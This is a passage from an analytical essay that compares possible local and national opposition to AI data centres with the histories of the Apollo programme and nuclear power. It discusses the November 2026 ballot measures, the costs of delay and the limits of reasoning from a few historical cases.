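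Local opponents of AI data centres have many more opportunities to block projects than Apollo's critics had. On 3 November 2026 voters decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, and 40 went against the industry (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). Voters approved five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month pauses. In Wilmington, Ohio, they rejected four proposals to rezone residential land for data centres. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, reports that voters were worried about electricity bills, land use and local control.

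These results exaggerate national hostility, because places tend to hold such votes when residents are already fighting a project. Nine of the 40 votes had no legal force, but some of the others will affect projects not yet proposed. Grove City, Ohio, for example, now requires voters' approval for any development using more than 20 megawatts of electricity.

AI is easier to delay than Apollo was, because more bodies can block it, but it is harder to stop. A local ban covers only one place, and a developer needs approval from only one town, whereas Congress could have cut the whole Apollo programme with a single vote.

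A national government could do much more. AI Impacts points out that at several stages of the supply chain for advanced chips, only one or a few companies in the world can do the most advanced work. Regulators could restrict AI by controlling those companies, without having to win a dispute in every town.

### Fear and foreign rivals

Apollo's critics mostly thought it was a waste of money, and its physical dangers fell mainly on astronauts who had volunteered. People fear that AI, like a nuclear reactor, could harm bystanders. Just Security cites a statistical analysis that associates the Three Mile Island accident with a 72 per cent fall in reactor construction worldwide. The accident can't have caused all of the fall, because orders in the United States had already collapsed. Still, an AI disaster that killed many members of the public would probably do the industry more harm than the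 Apollo 1 fire did NASA.

Fear could also slow AI without new laws. Some people who worry about the technology imagine a popular movement that makes working on it shameful, so that researchers leave, investors sell their shares and suppliers refuse to deal with AI companies. AI researchers are used to being admired and might take disgrace badly. But tobacco companies have stayed profitable through decades of public disapproval. It would also be hard to stigmatise AI researchers while so many people use what they make.

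Rivalry with China gives the government a reason to stay committed to AI. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, quoted in The Hill, says the country must win the AI race "just like we won the space race". As with Apollo, politicians find this argument more persuasive than the public does.

Rivalry does not guarantee funding, though. Congress cancelled the American supersonic airliner while Britain and France were test-flying Concorde, and NASA's budget was falling before the Moon race was over. But the AI race might hold politicians' attention longer than the space race did, because neither side can prove it has won.

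### What each history predicts

Apollo's history and nuclear power's lead to different expectations for AI:

| | If AI follows Apollo | If AI follows nuclear power |
|---|---|---|
| What causes the slowdown | The people paying no longer want more | Companies still want to build, but permission is slow and costly |
| Government research money | Falls once the race seems won or the goal is met | May continue even if construction slows |
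| New data centres | Fewer, because the money has gone | Later and more expensive, especially where opposition is strong |
| Public opinion | Warms once people have stopped paying | Falls sharply after an accident and takes decades to recover |

The comparison with Apollo applies directly only to public funding of AI. For private investment, the equivalent of Congress losing interest would be shareholders deciding that they had funded enough data centres.

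Data Center Watch counted 48 data centre projects worth $156 billion that local opposition blocked or delayed in 2025, and a record 20 cancellations in the first quarter of 2026 (Entrepreneur (2026)). New rules could add to these delays through what AI Impacts calls a "regulatory ratchet", in which regulations accumulate until building is no longer worthwhile.

But delay should hurt data centres less than it hurt reactors, because they take much less time to build. Suppose a company borrows $1 billion at 7 per cent interest and can't repay any of it until its project opens. A one-year delay adds $70 million in interest, and a ten-year delay adds about $970 million. Developers can also move elsewhere more easily than a utility with a half-built reactor could.

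The prediction that people will come to remember AI more kindly is less certain. Apollo's reputation recovered after the country had stopped paying for it. The Pessimists Archive adds that Apollo's story appeals to both parties, because Democrats can see it as a successful public programme and Republicans as a victory over communism. People will still be living with AI in thirty years, so their opinion of it will depend on how it has affected their jobs, bills and safety. Even a recovery in AI's reputation would not show that it had followed Apollo's path, since nuclear power is also "having a moment", as Axios puts it, thanks to AI's demand for electricity.

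Rents for space in existing data centres would be a better test than national spending, which could fall either because local opposition is limiting construction or because investors or customers have lost interest. If opposition is the cause and demand stays high, existing buildings become more valuable, so rents should rise fastest where permission is hardest to get. If investors or customers have lost interest, rents should fall almost everywhere. Comparing places also helps to separate the effect of opposition from that of transformer and turbine shortages, which affect builders across the country.

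The historical cases are also hard to classify by the same test. American utilities cancelled reactors in the 1970s for lack of demand, and those cancellations look more like the end of Apollo than a victory for protesters.

### What a handful of cases can show

The strongest objection to all these comparisons is that people choose the cases knowing how they ended. They cite nuclear power to warn the AI industry and Apollo to reassure it. AI Impacts has collected examples of technologies that regulation or disapproval held back, including geoengineering and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. But it concedes that governments have neither banned nor stifled most technologies, so its list has the same bias as any collection of famous cancellations.

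There are also too few cases to show which of the differences between them matter. This comparison uses seven features: who pays, whether there is a finish line, daily costs, customers, veto points, fear of harm and foreign rivals. If each could only be present or absent, there would be 2⁷ = 128 possible combinations. There are only about half a dozen cases, so a writer could make almost any one of the seven features seem decisive.

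A single case can still disprove a general claim. Apollo shows that a large programme can succeed without most people thinking it worth the money, and nuclear power shows that having paying customers does not protect an industry from long delays. Cases can also show how opponents succeed in ways that few people would have predicted. One county, for example, helped to close a finished reactor by refusing to plan an evacuation.

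Comparisons are more informative when the technology stays the same and the institutions differ. France and the United States both built reactors in the 1970s, but French protesters had far fewer ways to block them. The ballot measures of November 2026 will allow many more such comparisons. Within a few years, researchers will be able to compare towns that banned data centres with similar towns that did not, and see whether the bans reduced construction or moved it to the next county.
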